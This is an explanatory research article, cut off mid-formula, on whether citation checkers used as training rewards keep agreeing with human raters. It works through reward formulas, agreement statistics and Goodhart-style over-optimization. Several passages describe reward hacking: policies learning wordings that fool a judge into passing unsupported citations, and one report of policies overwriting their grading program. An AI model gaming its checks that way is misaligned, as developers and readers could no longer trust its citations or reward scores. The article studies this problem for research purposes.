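# Do citation checkers stay accurate on the outputs of models trained to satisfy them?

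## How a citation checker becomes a training reward

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, can search the web and write reports that cite a source for each claim. A citation is useful only if the source supports the claim. Checking this by hand is slow, so researchers build citation checkers (also called attribution verifiers), which are programs or models that judge whether a cited source supports a claim. Developers choose a checker based on how well its judgments agree with those of human raters on a fixed set of test cases.

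Some developers then use the checker to train a model to write cited answers. They score each answer with the checker and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and the model being trained is called the policy. Even if the checker agreed with human raters before training, it may not agree with them on the trained policy's answers.

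### What counts as support

"Support" needs a definition before anyone can measure agreement about it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement meets it if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to the source, [statement]", interpreting the statement in its context and at a given time. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked on its own, so the listener first uses the context to expand it, for example into "George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out". A passage that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports that sentence without stating his age, because the listener can work it out from the dates.

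The standard leaves truth aside. A claim that faithfully reports a mistaken source passes, and whether the source deserves trust is a separate judgment.

Human raters apply the standard in two steps. They first read the output without the source and say whether they can understand it. Rashkin and colleagues found that raters judge clarity strictly only when they can't see the source. The raters then see the source and say whether it fully supports all of the information in the output. They answer "no" if even one phrase is misleading, some context is missing or a detail is slightly altered. Five raters judged each example, and the majority decided the result.

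Across four datasets, two randomly chosen trained raters gave the same verdict on support in 88 to 92 percent of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when raters never differ, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Two members of the research team also rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, and the raters agreed less with this expert consensus than with each other, with alphas of 0.61 and 0.54. Where they differed, the experts tended to judge the model more harshly, so a checker that copied the raters exactly would also copy their leniency.

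### Two kinds of checker

One kind of citation checker is the entailment classifier, a model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) used an 11-billion-parameter classifier that takes the cited passage, the question and the answer and returns a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 or more counted as a pass. The other kind is the language-model judge, a general-purpose model that takes the claim, the source and a page of instructions and returns a rating, which a script turns into a number. Developers can loosen or tighten the judge's standard for support by rewriting a sentence, because that standard comes largely from its instructions, while the classifier's comes from its training examples.

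### The citation reward in DR Tulu

DR Tulu is an openly released model with 8 billion parameters that writes long answers to research questions, citing web pages and scientific papers. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained it with a reward in several parts. The main part scores the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the question. An auxiliary part scores the citations, using ratings from a language-model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

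1. The scoring program splits the answer into claims. The policy tags the text it wants to support with the identifiers of snippets, the short extracts that its searches returned, so each claim comes with a list of identifiers, possibly empty.
2. For each claim with citations, the program looks up the cited snippets and joins them into one block of evidence.
3. The judge rates how far the evidence supports the claim: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for none. Call this r. If the claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and r is 0 if it does and 1 if it does not.
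4. The judge rates whether the evidence is relevant to the claim at all, 1 or 0. Call this p. A claim without citations gets p = 1 automatically.
5. The program combines the two numbers into F1 = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0, and averages F1 over all claims.
6. It computes a format score, the share of cited identifiers that belong to snippets the policy really retrieved. An answer with no citations gets 0 here.
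7. The citation reward is 0.6 × mean F1 + 0.4 × format score.

A claim with partial support and relevant evidence earns 0.67, not 0.5, because of how F1 combines its inputs, but a human rater applying the attribution standard would fail it. The format score also gives up to 0.4 for identifiers that exist, regardless of what the snippets behind them contain.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts this reward for another 8-billion-parameter research model. It keeps the per-claim F1 and the weights of 0.6 for F1 and 0.4 for format, but changes the format score to Q × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n). Here Q is the share of valid identifiers multiplied by the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful (at least four words or similar units, and 18 characters). The term d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the answer, and n reaches its maximum of 1 at six distinct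 valid citations. The whole citation reward has a weight of 0.2 in the total, against 0.5 for the rubric, so the judge's verdicts on support and relevance determine 0.12 of the maximum total reward.

Zhu and colleagues also publish the judge's instructions, which are looser than the human standard. "Fully supported" requires only that most of the statement's information come from the snippet. "Partially supported" means that more than half of the statement has support, while a small portion is missing from the snippet or contradicts it. Human raters must find support for the whole statement. Even a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore accept some citations that a human rater would reject, and improving the judge's reading ability would not close that gap.

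### One answer, scored by hand

Suppose someone asks about the tram in Lindhaven, an invented town, and the policy retrieves two snippets. Snippet A is the sentence "The Lindhaven tram opened in 1911 and closed in 1962." Snippet B gives the town's population. The policy then writes five claims, and the judge makes no mistakes.

| Claim | Cites | r | p | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tram opened in 1911. | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
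| It closed in 1962 because passengers preferred the bus. | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A rebuilt line has run since 2015. | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At its peak it carried 9,000 people a day. | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Its history is easy to summarize. | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean F1 is 2.67 / 5 = 0.53. Both identifiers are genuine, so DR Tulu's format score is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 = 0.72. DeepRubric's format score would be lower because the answer has only two citations, and the reward would be between 0.63 and 0.67, depending on where in the text the citations fall.

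A human rater would accept one of the three citations, the one for the opening date. The 0.72 that the checker gives in training is the proxy reward. The true reward is the score the intended standard would give, which nobody computes during the run.

The policy can now improve both the answer and its score by deleting "because passengers preferred the bus", which leaves a claim that snippet A fully supports. F1 for that claim rises to 1, and the reward rises from 0.72 to 0.76. The policy can also get a reward of 0.76 without improving the answer, by rewording the reason so that the judge overlooks it and answers "fully supported".

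### What training does with the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the scoring program grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Shao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, eight in both projects. An answer's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group. In the simplest version, this is its reward minus the group's average. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

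Suppose seven of eight answers to the tram question score 0.72 and the eighth scores 0.76 because its wording misled the judge. The group average is 0.725, so the eighth answer has an advantage of +0.035 and each of the others has −0.005. The update therefore favors the eighth answer's wording. The algorithm receives only the scores, so it reinforces a lucky phrase as much as a real correction that earns the same score.

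Each such update changes the policy very little, but training makes many of them. DR Tulu was trained for 4,000 steps, with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt at each step, or about a million answers in total. If the judge makes a mistake on one phrase in a thousand, that mistake will turn up repeatedly, and each time the phrase will become a little more common. The harm therefore depends both on how often the checker errs and on whether the policy triggers those errors. An error is exploitable if the checker accepts a citation that doesn't support its claim and the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

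Some shortcuts work even when the checker makes no error. If a policy copies a snippet word for word into its answer, the judge gives it full marks for support, and a human rater would agree. Shao and colleagues mention verbatim copying as a way to maximize citation precision, and they rely on the rubric, the other part of their reward, to penalize it.

The volume of citations is also why human raters cannot simply take over the scoring. Shao and colleagues used the citation reward for only part of the training. They switched it off after step 650, when it had stopped improving and the calls to the judge were slowing the run, and switched it back on from step 3,350 to the end because citation quality had dropped. The reward still scored about 330,000 answers. The finished model writes 36 citations per answer on a benchmark of scientific questions, and at that rate those answers would contain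 about 12 million citations. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, practiced raters took 73 seconds to judge a short conversational answer. At that pace, five verdicts on each of 12 million citations would take well over a century of work around the clock.

### Measuring agreement

Four statistics, all computed from one table of counts, describe how well a checker matches human raters. The numbers here are invented.

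| | Raters: supporting | Raters: unsupporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| Checker rejects | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all citations on which checker and raters agree: (140 + 40) / 200 = 90 percent.

The *false-pass rate* is the share of unsupporting citations that the checker accepts: 10 / 50 = 20 percent.

The *false-fail rate* is the share of supporting citations that it rejects: 10 / 150 = 6.7 percent.

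*Cohen's kappa* corrects accuracy for the agreement expected by chance if each party accepted at random at its own overall rate. Here both accept 75 percent, so chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Filling in such a table for a judge with three ratings also requires deciding whether "partially supported" counts as acceptance. Under the human standard it should not, but in the DR Tulu reward it earns two-thirds of the credit.

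The checker's two kinds of error affect training very differently. A false fail discourages the policy from a good citation, which wastes some effort and may make the policy overly cautious, while a false pass rewards it for a bad one. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, and when most test citations are good, it mostly reflects the false-fail rate.

### Two kinds of agreement

Each agreement figure in such a table applies only to the citations that the raters and the checker judged. When developers validate a checker, they report static agreement, which is measured on a fixed test set that contains no outputs from policies trained against the checker. On-policy agreement is the same measure on the current outputs of the policy being trained against the checker. A gap can open between the two even if the checker doesn't change.

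Suppose the 50 unsupporting citations in the table are of two kinds. Forty are plain mismatches, with a snippet on some other subject, and the checker accepts two of them. Ten are near misses, where the snippet supports all but one clause of the claim, and the checker accepts eight. It therefore accepts 10 of the 50, which gives the false-pass rate of 20 percent. Training removes the plain mismatches quickly because they get almost no reward. Suppose that afterwards 180 of every 200 citations are sound and the other 20 are all near misses. The checker still accepts eight in ten near misses, so its false-pass rate rises to 80 percent.

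In this invented case, training improved the citations, raising the share of sound ones from 75 to 90 percent. If the false-fail rate stays the same, the checker's accuracy falls only from 90 to 86 percent. Kappa falls much further, partly because so few unsupporting citations remain. Yet the checker is now nearly useless for finding the bad citations that are left, and every further reward for a near miss pushes the policy toward writing more of them. The false-pass rate can rise without the answers getting worse, so evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other.

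Bohnet and colleagues found a mild form of the problem without any reinforcement learning. Across their question-answering systems, the classifier's average score and the average human rating correlated at 0.96, but on individual questions the correlation was much lower and varied from system to system. The weaker correlation matters more for training, because a reward acts on individual answers and claims. They also used the classifier in two systems to pick the best of 50 retrieved passages to cite. The share of answers that human raters judged attributable rose from 65.5 to 71.4 percent in one system and from 55.6 to 59.0 percent in the other, but both gains were smaller than the classifier's scores predicted from the trend across the other systems. Bohnet and colleagues therefore endorsed the classifier for measuring systems during development, provided it was not also a component of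 them. Choosing among 50 passages is light pressure compared with thousands of training steps, and it also differs in kind, since the passages already existed and were not written to score well with the classifier.

In DR Tulu's training, a run that started from the raw base model reached a higher overall reward than one that started from a model already trained on examples, but it did far worse on outside benchmarks. Shao and colleagues say the first run may have exploited GPT-4.1-mini's preferences, but they also point to differences between their training rubrics and those of the benchmarks. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Among runs from the same starting model, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together.

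Developers measure a checker's false-pass and false-fail rates on the citations in a test set. During training, the checker instead scores citations that the policy has learned to write because the checker accepts them. The question is how far the two error rates move as this distribution shifts, and whether the true reward keeps rising while they do.

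## The case that a checker validated on a benchmark can be trained against

A developer can test a citation checker on a benchmark once, before training, and then leave it alone while the policy learns. The argument for this is that good checkers agree with human labels almost as well as trained raters agree with each other, and their remaining disagreements have no pattern. Training averages over a very large number of answers, so these disagreements cancel out while the real difference between good and bad citations adds up. On this view, a high benchmark score is reason enough to start training.

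Several groups build on this reasoning. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, trace it to 2022, when Menick and colleagues trained with a reward from a model that judged whether a quoted passage supported a claim. The developers of DR Tulu and DeepRubric rely on it when they use a language-model judge to score citations. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI built their own citation reward and had people check its judge. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) state the general claim about noise in the title of their paper, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*.

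### A human check of 164 verdicts

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) designed the Tsinghua and Zhipu reward, citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), for search agents, which are models that browse the web over many steps to find one hard-to-find answer. A language model first splits each training question into single facts with the names left blank. A judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, then checks whether the agent's final response fills in the blanks and whether the cited web pages fully support each completed fact. A program discards any supported fact that does not connect to the final answer through other supported facts. The score is the share of the original facts that remain.

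Zhang and colleagues limit the damage a wrong verdict can do. A correct final answer earns 0.7, and only then can the citation score add at most 0.3, so a false pass can't raise the score of a wrong answer. The program also reads at most 20 cited addresses per response, so the agent gains nothing by citing hundreds of pages.

To validate the judge, Zhang and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on ten of the agent's runs. The judge was right on 125 of 128 names (97.7 percent) and 156 of 164 verdicts about facts and citations (95.1 percent). If the verdicts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure would be about 91 to 97 percent, but they came from only ten runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

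The paper does not report how many of the eight errors were false passes and how many were false fails, so the false-pass rate can't be worked out from the 95.1 percent accuracy. On a set of test questions, the judge found support for 6.2 of every 8.0 facts whose names the agent had filled in. If it accepted the same share of the 164 facts, it rejected about 37. The false-pass rate would then be anywhere from zero, if all eight errors were false fails, to about 18 percent (8 of 45 unsupported facts), if all eight were false passes.

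According to the appendix on the review, the runs came from "DeepDive-30B-SFT". In the paper's tables, this is the model after supervised training on 832 example runs written by another model, GLM-4.6, and before any reinforcement learning. The reviewers therefore measured static agreement and did not rate citations from the agent that had trained for three passes through the data with the judge as part of its reward.

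The results after training are encouraging but don't fill that gap. On the test questions, supported facts rose from 6.2 to 6.6 out of 10.1, but the judging procedure itself produced those counts. The gain is about four percentage points, and the judge's error rate before training was about 5%, so a slightly more lenient judge could account for all of the gain.

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence in the final answers, which an evaluator compares with a known solution. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, the agent trained with the citation judge answered 24.8 percent correctly, up from 20.5 percent before reinforcement learning. An agent trained only on whether its final answer was correct reached 18.9 percent. Training with the citation judge therefore made the agent better at finding answers, which is hard to reconcile with a badly corrupted reward. These scores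 don't measure whether a human rater would accept more of the citations.

### Eight judges on deliberately damaged citations

Leung and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested judges much more thoroughly, though without training anything. They generated a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, in which each claim cited a web page. They then damaged about 60 percent of the claims using 19 strategies, such as changing a date or number, swapping cause and effect, or replacing the source with a real page on the wrong subject. In one example, the claim calls a Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. A judge should find the source relevant but the claim unsupported.

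The report contains 624 pairs of a claim and a citation. Six language models labeled each pair for relevance and for factual support. A human reviewer checked all 1,248 decisions and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. About 115 of the pairs, or 18.4 percent, count as factually supported. Leung and colleagues kept this share low to make the test hard.

They then scored eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose Cohen's kappa on factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. The trained human raters in the study by Rashkin and colleagues reached 0.69 to 0.79 on a similar statistic, so the best judge is close to the bottom of the human range, though the comparison is rough because the data differ. The judges also had stricter instructions than DeepRubric's judge, because they had to count a fact missing from the source as unsupported.

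Leung and colleagues also computed F1, which here combines the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that the judge accepts. The judges' F1 scores on factual support were too close to separate statistically, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. Leung and colleagues conclude that developers don't need the most expensive model but do need to check which way a judge errs, as two of the judges illustrate. The false-pass rates below follow from the published F1 scores, the false-fail rates and the number of supported pairs.

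| Factual support | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| False-fail rate | 18% | 47% |
| False-pass rate | 14% | 2% |

The two judges are equally good on both summary scores, but they would be very different as rewards. GPT-OSS-120B would almost never reward a bad citation, but it would also fail to reward nearly half of the good ones, which might teach a policy to cite less. GPT-5.4-mini would reward one in seven bad citations.

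Leung and colleagues say the judges' main weakness is that they are too strict. Together, the eight judges rejected at least 86 percent of the claims damaged by even the subtlest strategies. This strictness favors the case for training against them, since accepting a bad citation is more dangerous than rejecting a good one. The description fits GPT-5.4-mini less well, because by the same arithmetic it accepted about 71 bad citations and rejected about 21 good ones.

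The labels have weaknesses too. Two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also on the panel of six that proposed the labels, and the human reviewer started from the panel's verdicts. On the 115 support decisions where the panel split, its members matched the reviewer's final label only 43 to 67 percent of the time. All 624 pairs come from one document. The types of damage also came from a list the researchers wrote, whereas a policy in training would produce whatever kind of bad citation the judge accepts.

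### Why random errors should only slow training

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a good citation and 0 for a bad one. A checker that makes random errors gives a good citation its reward with probability 1 minus the false-fail rate, and a bad one with probability equal to the false-pass rate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, write both cases as one formula:

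expected reward = false-pass rate + J × true reward, where J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate.

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts good and bad citations equally often, and negative for one that accepts bad citations more often than good ones.

The invented checker from the agreement table had a false-pass rate of 20 percent and a false-fail rate of 6.7 percent, so J is 0.733. A bad citation gets an average reward of 0.2, and a good one gets 0.2 + 0.733 = 0.933. An answer with 90 percent good citations therefore has an expected reward of 0.86, and one with 70 percent has 0.713. The true gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.147, but the better answer still has the higher expected reward. The constant 0.2 drops out because the training algorithm subtracts the group's average from every reward.

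Averaging over claims strengthens the argument. If the checker accepts one in five bad citations, its verdict on a single bad citation is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.4. For an answer with 36 citations, all bad, the standard deviation of the average verdict is 0.4 / 6, or about 0.07, provided that the errors are independent.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. They consider the GRPO algorithm with answers that are simply right or wrong, and let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong one. They use the full version of GRPO's advantage, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. The average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ, and p changes at the rate

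dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive (as long as p is strictly between 0 and 1), so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is below zero, they take over. At exactly zero, training has no direction.

When half of the answers are wrong, a perfect checker gives σ = 0.5 and an advantage gap of 2. The checker with J = 0.733 gives a gap of about 1.48, so learning runs at roughly three-quarters of full speed. A checker that errs 40 percent of the time on both right and wrong answers has J = 0.2 and a gap of 0.4, which slows learning to one-fifth of full speed. In all three cases, the formula predicts that p eventually reaches zero. Rad and colleagues describe this as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how long training takes but not where it ends.

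### Experiments with noisy rewards

The best-known test uses mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers exactly. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on a fixed share of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right answers did not. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 4.8 percent on 500 test problems before training. It reached 75.9 percent with clean rewards and 72.0 percent with rewards flipped on 40 percent of the questions. At 50 percent, where J is zero, it learned nothing.

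The failure at 50 percent makes the result at 40 percent more convincing, because models sometimes improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same test. If a similar effect had produced the gain in Lv and colleagues' experiment, the gain should have appeared at 50 percent as well.

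Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the verdicts. Performance rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the formula predicts. The errors still limited performance because training lasted only two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi list a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, they list scores of 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes.

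Plesner and colleagues varied the false-fail and false-pass rates separately, also on programming tasks, and recorded each run's best score. With both rates at 5 percent, the score was 0.892. With both at 15 percent, close to GPT-5.4-mini's rates on the citation benchmark, it was 0.899. With 50 percent false fails and 5 percent false passes, close to GPT-OSS-120B's rates, it was 0.896. If the errors of citation judges behaved like these artificial ones, either judge would train a policy about as well as a checker with both error rates at 5 percent.

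The run with both rates at 50 percent reached 0.781 even though its verdicts carried no information about correctness. A score of 0.78 is therefore closer to a baseline than to a success, and noise can show its effect only within a narrow range. The runs also used a single random seed, and picking each run's best score inflates the results of unstable ones.

Errors that nobody added on purpose are a more realistic test. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used programming tasks whose original tests are too weak and let some wrong programs through. The weak tests rewarded 8.82 percent of answers that they should have rejected, although inspection found that only about half of those were really wrong. Training did not make such answers more common in any of three model families, and in one family they became rarer. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the reward during training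 by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. This is good evidence that a checker with real flaws can be safe to train against. However, it may not apply to a language-model judge, which reads the claim and the source as text, whereas a unit test runs the program and is unaffected by its wording.

Other results show that even random errors can harm training. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family, collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30 percent of the questions, although J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Plesner and colleagues found that errors affecting whole groups of answers did little harm up to 15 percent, but flipping the rewards for 10 percent of individual answers lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When the amount of training is fixed, or the model is penalized for moving far from its starting point, noise can lower the final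 result as well as delay it. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81 percent or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges at 92 percent or more improved it. The two citation judges in the table fall between these levels, at about 85 and 89 percent.

### Agreement that changes with the dataset

The formula needs a value of J, and a developer usually takes it from a benchmark. The value depends heavily on which benchmark.

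*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) collected seven sets of human-labeled citations and tested the checkers available in early 2024 on them. One set, AttributedQA, has mostly short factual questions, while another, ExpertQA, has questions that specialists wrote about their own fields. Half of the test citations in each set support their claims, so the published error counts convert directly into rates. On AttributedQA, GPT-4, answering without written reasoning, had a false-pass rate of 31 percent and a false-fail rate of 6 percent, so J was 0.63. On ExpertQA, the rates were 66 and 16 percent, and J was 0.18. Additional training on labeled examples raised the best ExpertQA score only from 60.4 to 61.8, on a scale where guessing gives about 50.

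Li and colleagues examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5 and attributed about 27 percent to a difference in evidence, because the human raters had read the whole web page and the model had only an extract. About two-thirds came from missing a detail, such as a number or a condition, or from failing to draw an obvious inference.

A year later, Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found the same instability in five newer checkers on 14 datasets. The two best, GPT-4-turbo and the open 7-billion-parameter model Bespoke-MiniCheck, had nearly identical average scores. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68 percent of supported claims and rejected 53 percent of unsupported ones, so J was 0.21. Bespoke-MiniCheck's rates were almost the reverse. Godbole and Jia recommend validating a checker by hand on every new subject area and every new system whose output it will judge.

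These models are now old, and newer judges may do better on ExpertQA. But even the old figures don't refute the noise argument. Lv and colleagues produced a J of 0.2 by flipping 40 percent of the questions, and their model still learned. Under the noise argument, agreement can drop on difficult material as long as J stays above zero.

### What "random" has to mean

That answer depends on an assumption that El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They assume that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on the question and on whether the model's answer is right. Under this assumption, they can estimate the two error rates from a small labeled sample and correct the training signal for them. On one set of programming tasks, the correction raised accuracy from 9.0 to 10.5 percent for one model and from 8.6 to 8.7 percent for another.

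For citations, the assumption means that every unsupported claim has the same chance of passing, however the policy words it. Godbole and Jia's data contradict this even without training. On summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source, and a policy can vary how much it copies.

When a checker's error rate depends on a citation's wording, its average J no longer determines the direction of training. Training favors any kind of bad citation that the checker accepts more often than good ones. The invented checker accepts 93.3 percent of good citations, so a bad citation would need a wording that passes more often than that. The bar is much lower with a strict checker such as GPT-OSS-120B, which accepts only 2 percent of bad citations overall but also only 53 percent of good ones. A wording that got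 bad citations past it 60 percent of the time would be rewarded more often than good citations are.

Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may also drift during the run as the policy and the checker change, and that their equation gives the direction of learning only at a given moment. Humans checked the CaRR judge before reinforcement learning began, so the 95.1 percent figure applies to the citations the agent wrote at that point.

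## The case that training breaks a fixed checker's agreement with humans

The noise argument relies on the policy being unable to influence the checker's error rates. Critics of fixed checkers reply that training raises those rates, because it selects for answers the checker overrates.

Their argument is a case of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

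### Four ways a measure can fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied them to language models trained to maximize a learned score.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a checker's score is the true quality of a citation plus an independent random error, the citations with the best scores are partly good and partly lucky. When quality and error are both normally distributed and measured from their averages, Gao and colleagues give this formula:

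expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of quality, the factor is 0.8, so a gain of 2 points in the score brings 1.6 points of quality. Quality keeps rising with the score, but by less. The noise argument for fixed checkers applies to this case.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes outputs outside the range where score and quality are correlated. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. A citation checker could fail similarly if it relied on shared wording. Claims that repeat much of a source's wording are usually supported by it, but a policy could learn to copy a sentence and change the one word that determines whether the source supports it. *Embedded Agency*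 (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal type is harder to anticipate.

In causal Goodhart, the score and quality have a common cause. Careful writers tend to cite often, but adding citations to a careless answer doesn't make it careful. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the checker. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak for that, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

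Heavy optimization can be useless or harmful, depending on how the gap between score and goal is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that gaps with a long tail, meaning rare but very large overestimates, favor the harmful outcome. A benchmark is a poor way to find rare errors. If the checker wrongly accepts one citation in a thousand, a random sample of 624 citations, the number of pairs in the test by Leung and colleagues, has a 54 percent chance of containing no such error. This is why *No Free Checker*, a survey of checkers for robots by Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), treats a deliberate search for wrongly scored inputs as a separate test from agreement on a fixed set.

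### How accuracy falls while the checker stays the same

Suppose half of ordinary citations are unsound, and a checker judges 95 percent of ordinary citations correctly. Suppose there is also a rare, misleading kind of citation that never supports its claim, and the checker wrongly accepts 90 percent of these. For example, the claim might report a study's result accurately but assign it to the wrong group of patients. The checker's overall accuracy and false-pass rate then depend on how common the misleading kind is.

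| Misleading kind, share of all citations | Accuracy | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.3% | 8% |
| 20% | 78.0% | 33% |
| 60% | 44.0% | 69% |

As in the earlier example of near misses, only the mixture has changed, not the checker.

A mixture can also change for reasons unrelated to the checker. A policy that moves from history questions to medical ones will write text unlike the test set, and the checker may be more or less accurate on it. This is ordinary distribution shift. In contrast, when training selects on the checker's errors, the reward pushes the policy toward whatever the checker overrates, which leaves a recognizable pattern in the errors. False passes become more common, and false fails become rarer because training discourages whatever the checker rejects, rightly or wrongly.

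How strongly training favors misleading citations depends on how often the checker accepts the policy's ordinary ones. A simple training scheme might keep the accepted citations in each round and teach the policy to write each kind in the proportion found among them. If the policy's searches turn up a supporting source only half the time, the checker accepts half of the ordinary citations and 90 percent of the misleading ones. Each round then multiplies the odds of a misleading citation by 1.8. The misleading share of citations grows from 2 percent to 56 percent after seven rounds and 69 percent after eight.

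Now suppose the searches always find a supporting source. The checker accepts 95 percent of ordinary citations but only 90 percent of misleading ones, so the misleading ones slowly disappear. Gupta and Joshi report a similar dependence in experiments where the policy could overwrite its grading program. This cheating succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

### Over-optimization curves

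Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect score. Human raters would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters instead. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices, and optimized policies against the smaller models. At each stage they scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

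They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for an unchanged policy and grows as its answers become less typical of the original. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 2.9 nats for picking the best of 50, as Bohnet and colleagues did with passages, and 5.9 nats for picking the best of 1,000.

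With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast that improvement erodes. Both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted at n = 60,000.

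Both curves rise and then fall. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. In these experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A run whose true quality peaked at step 1,000 would therefore have lost its whole gain by about step 2,700, if the formula holds that far. The reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress. Regressional Goodhart, the effect of noise in the score, can't explain the fall, because under it quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

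Some of their findings favor fixed checkers. The erosion term β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, and more training labels also helped. They found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out test data hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size. If so, a static test would be informative, at least among models of one family trained on the same labels.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. They measured quality by GPT-4's preferences between answers.

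Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain the early part of the curve. If the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy that has moved by K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its reward model. A second ceiling depends on M, the number of labeled comparisons behind the reward model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

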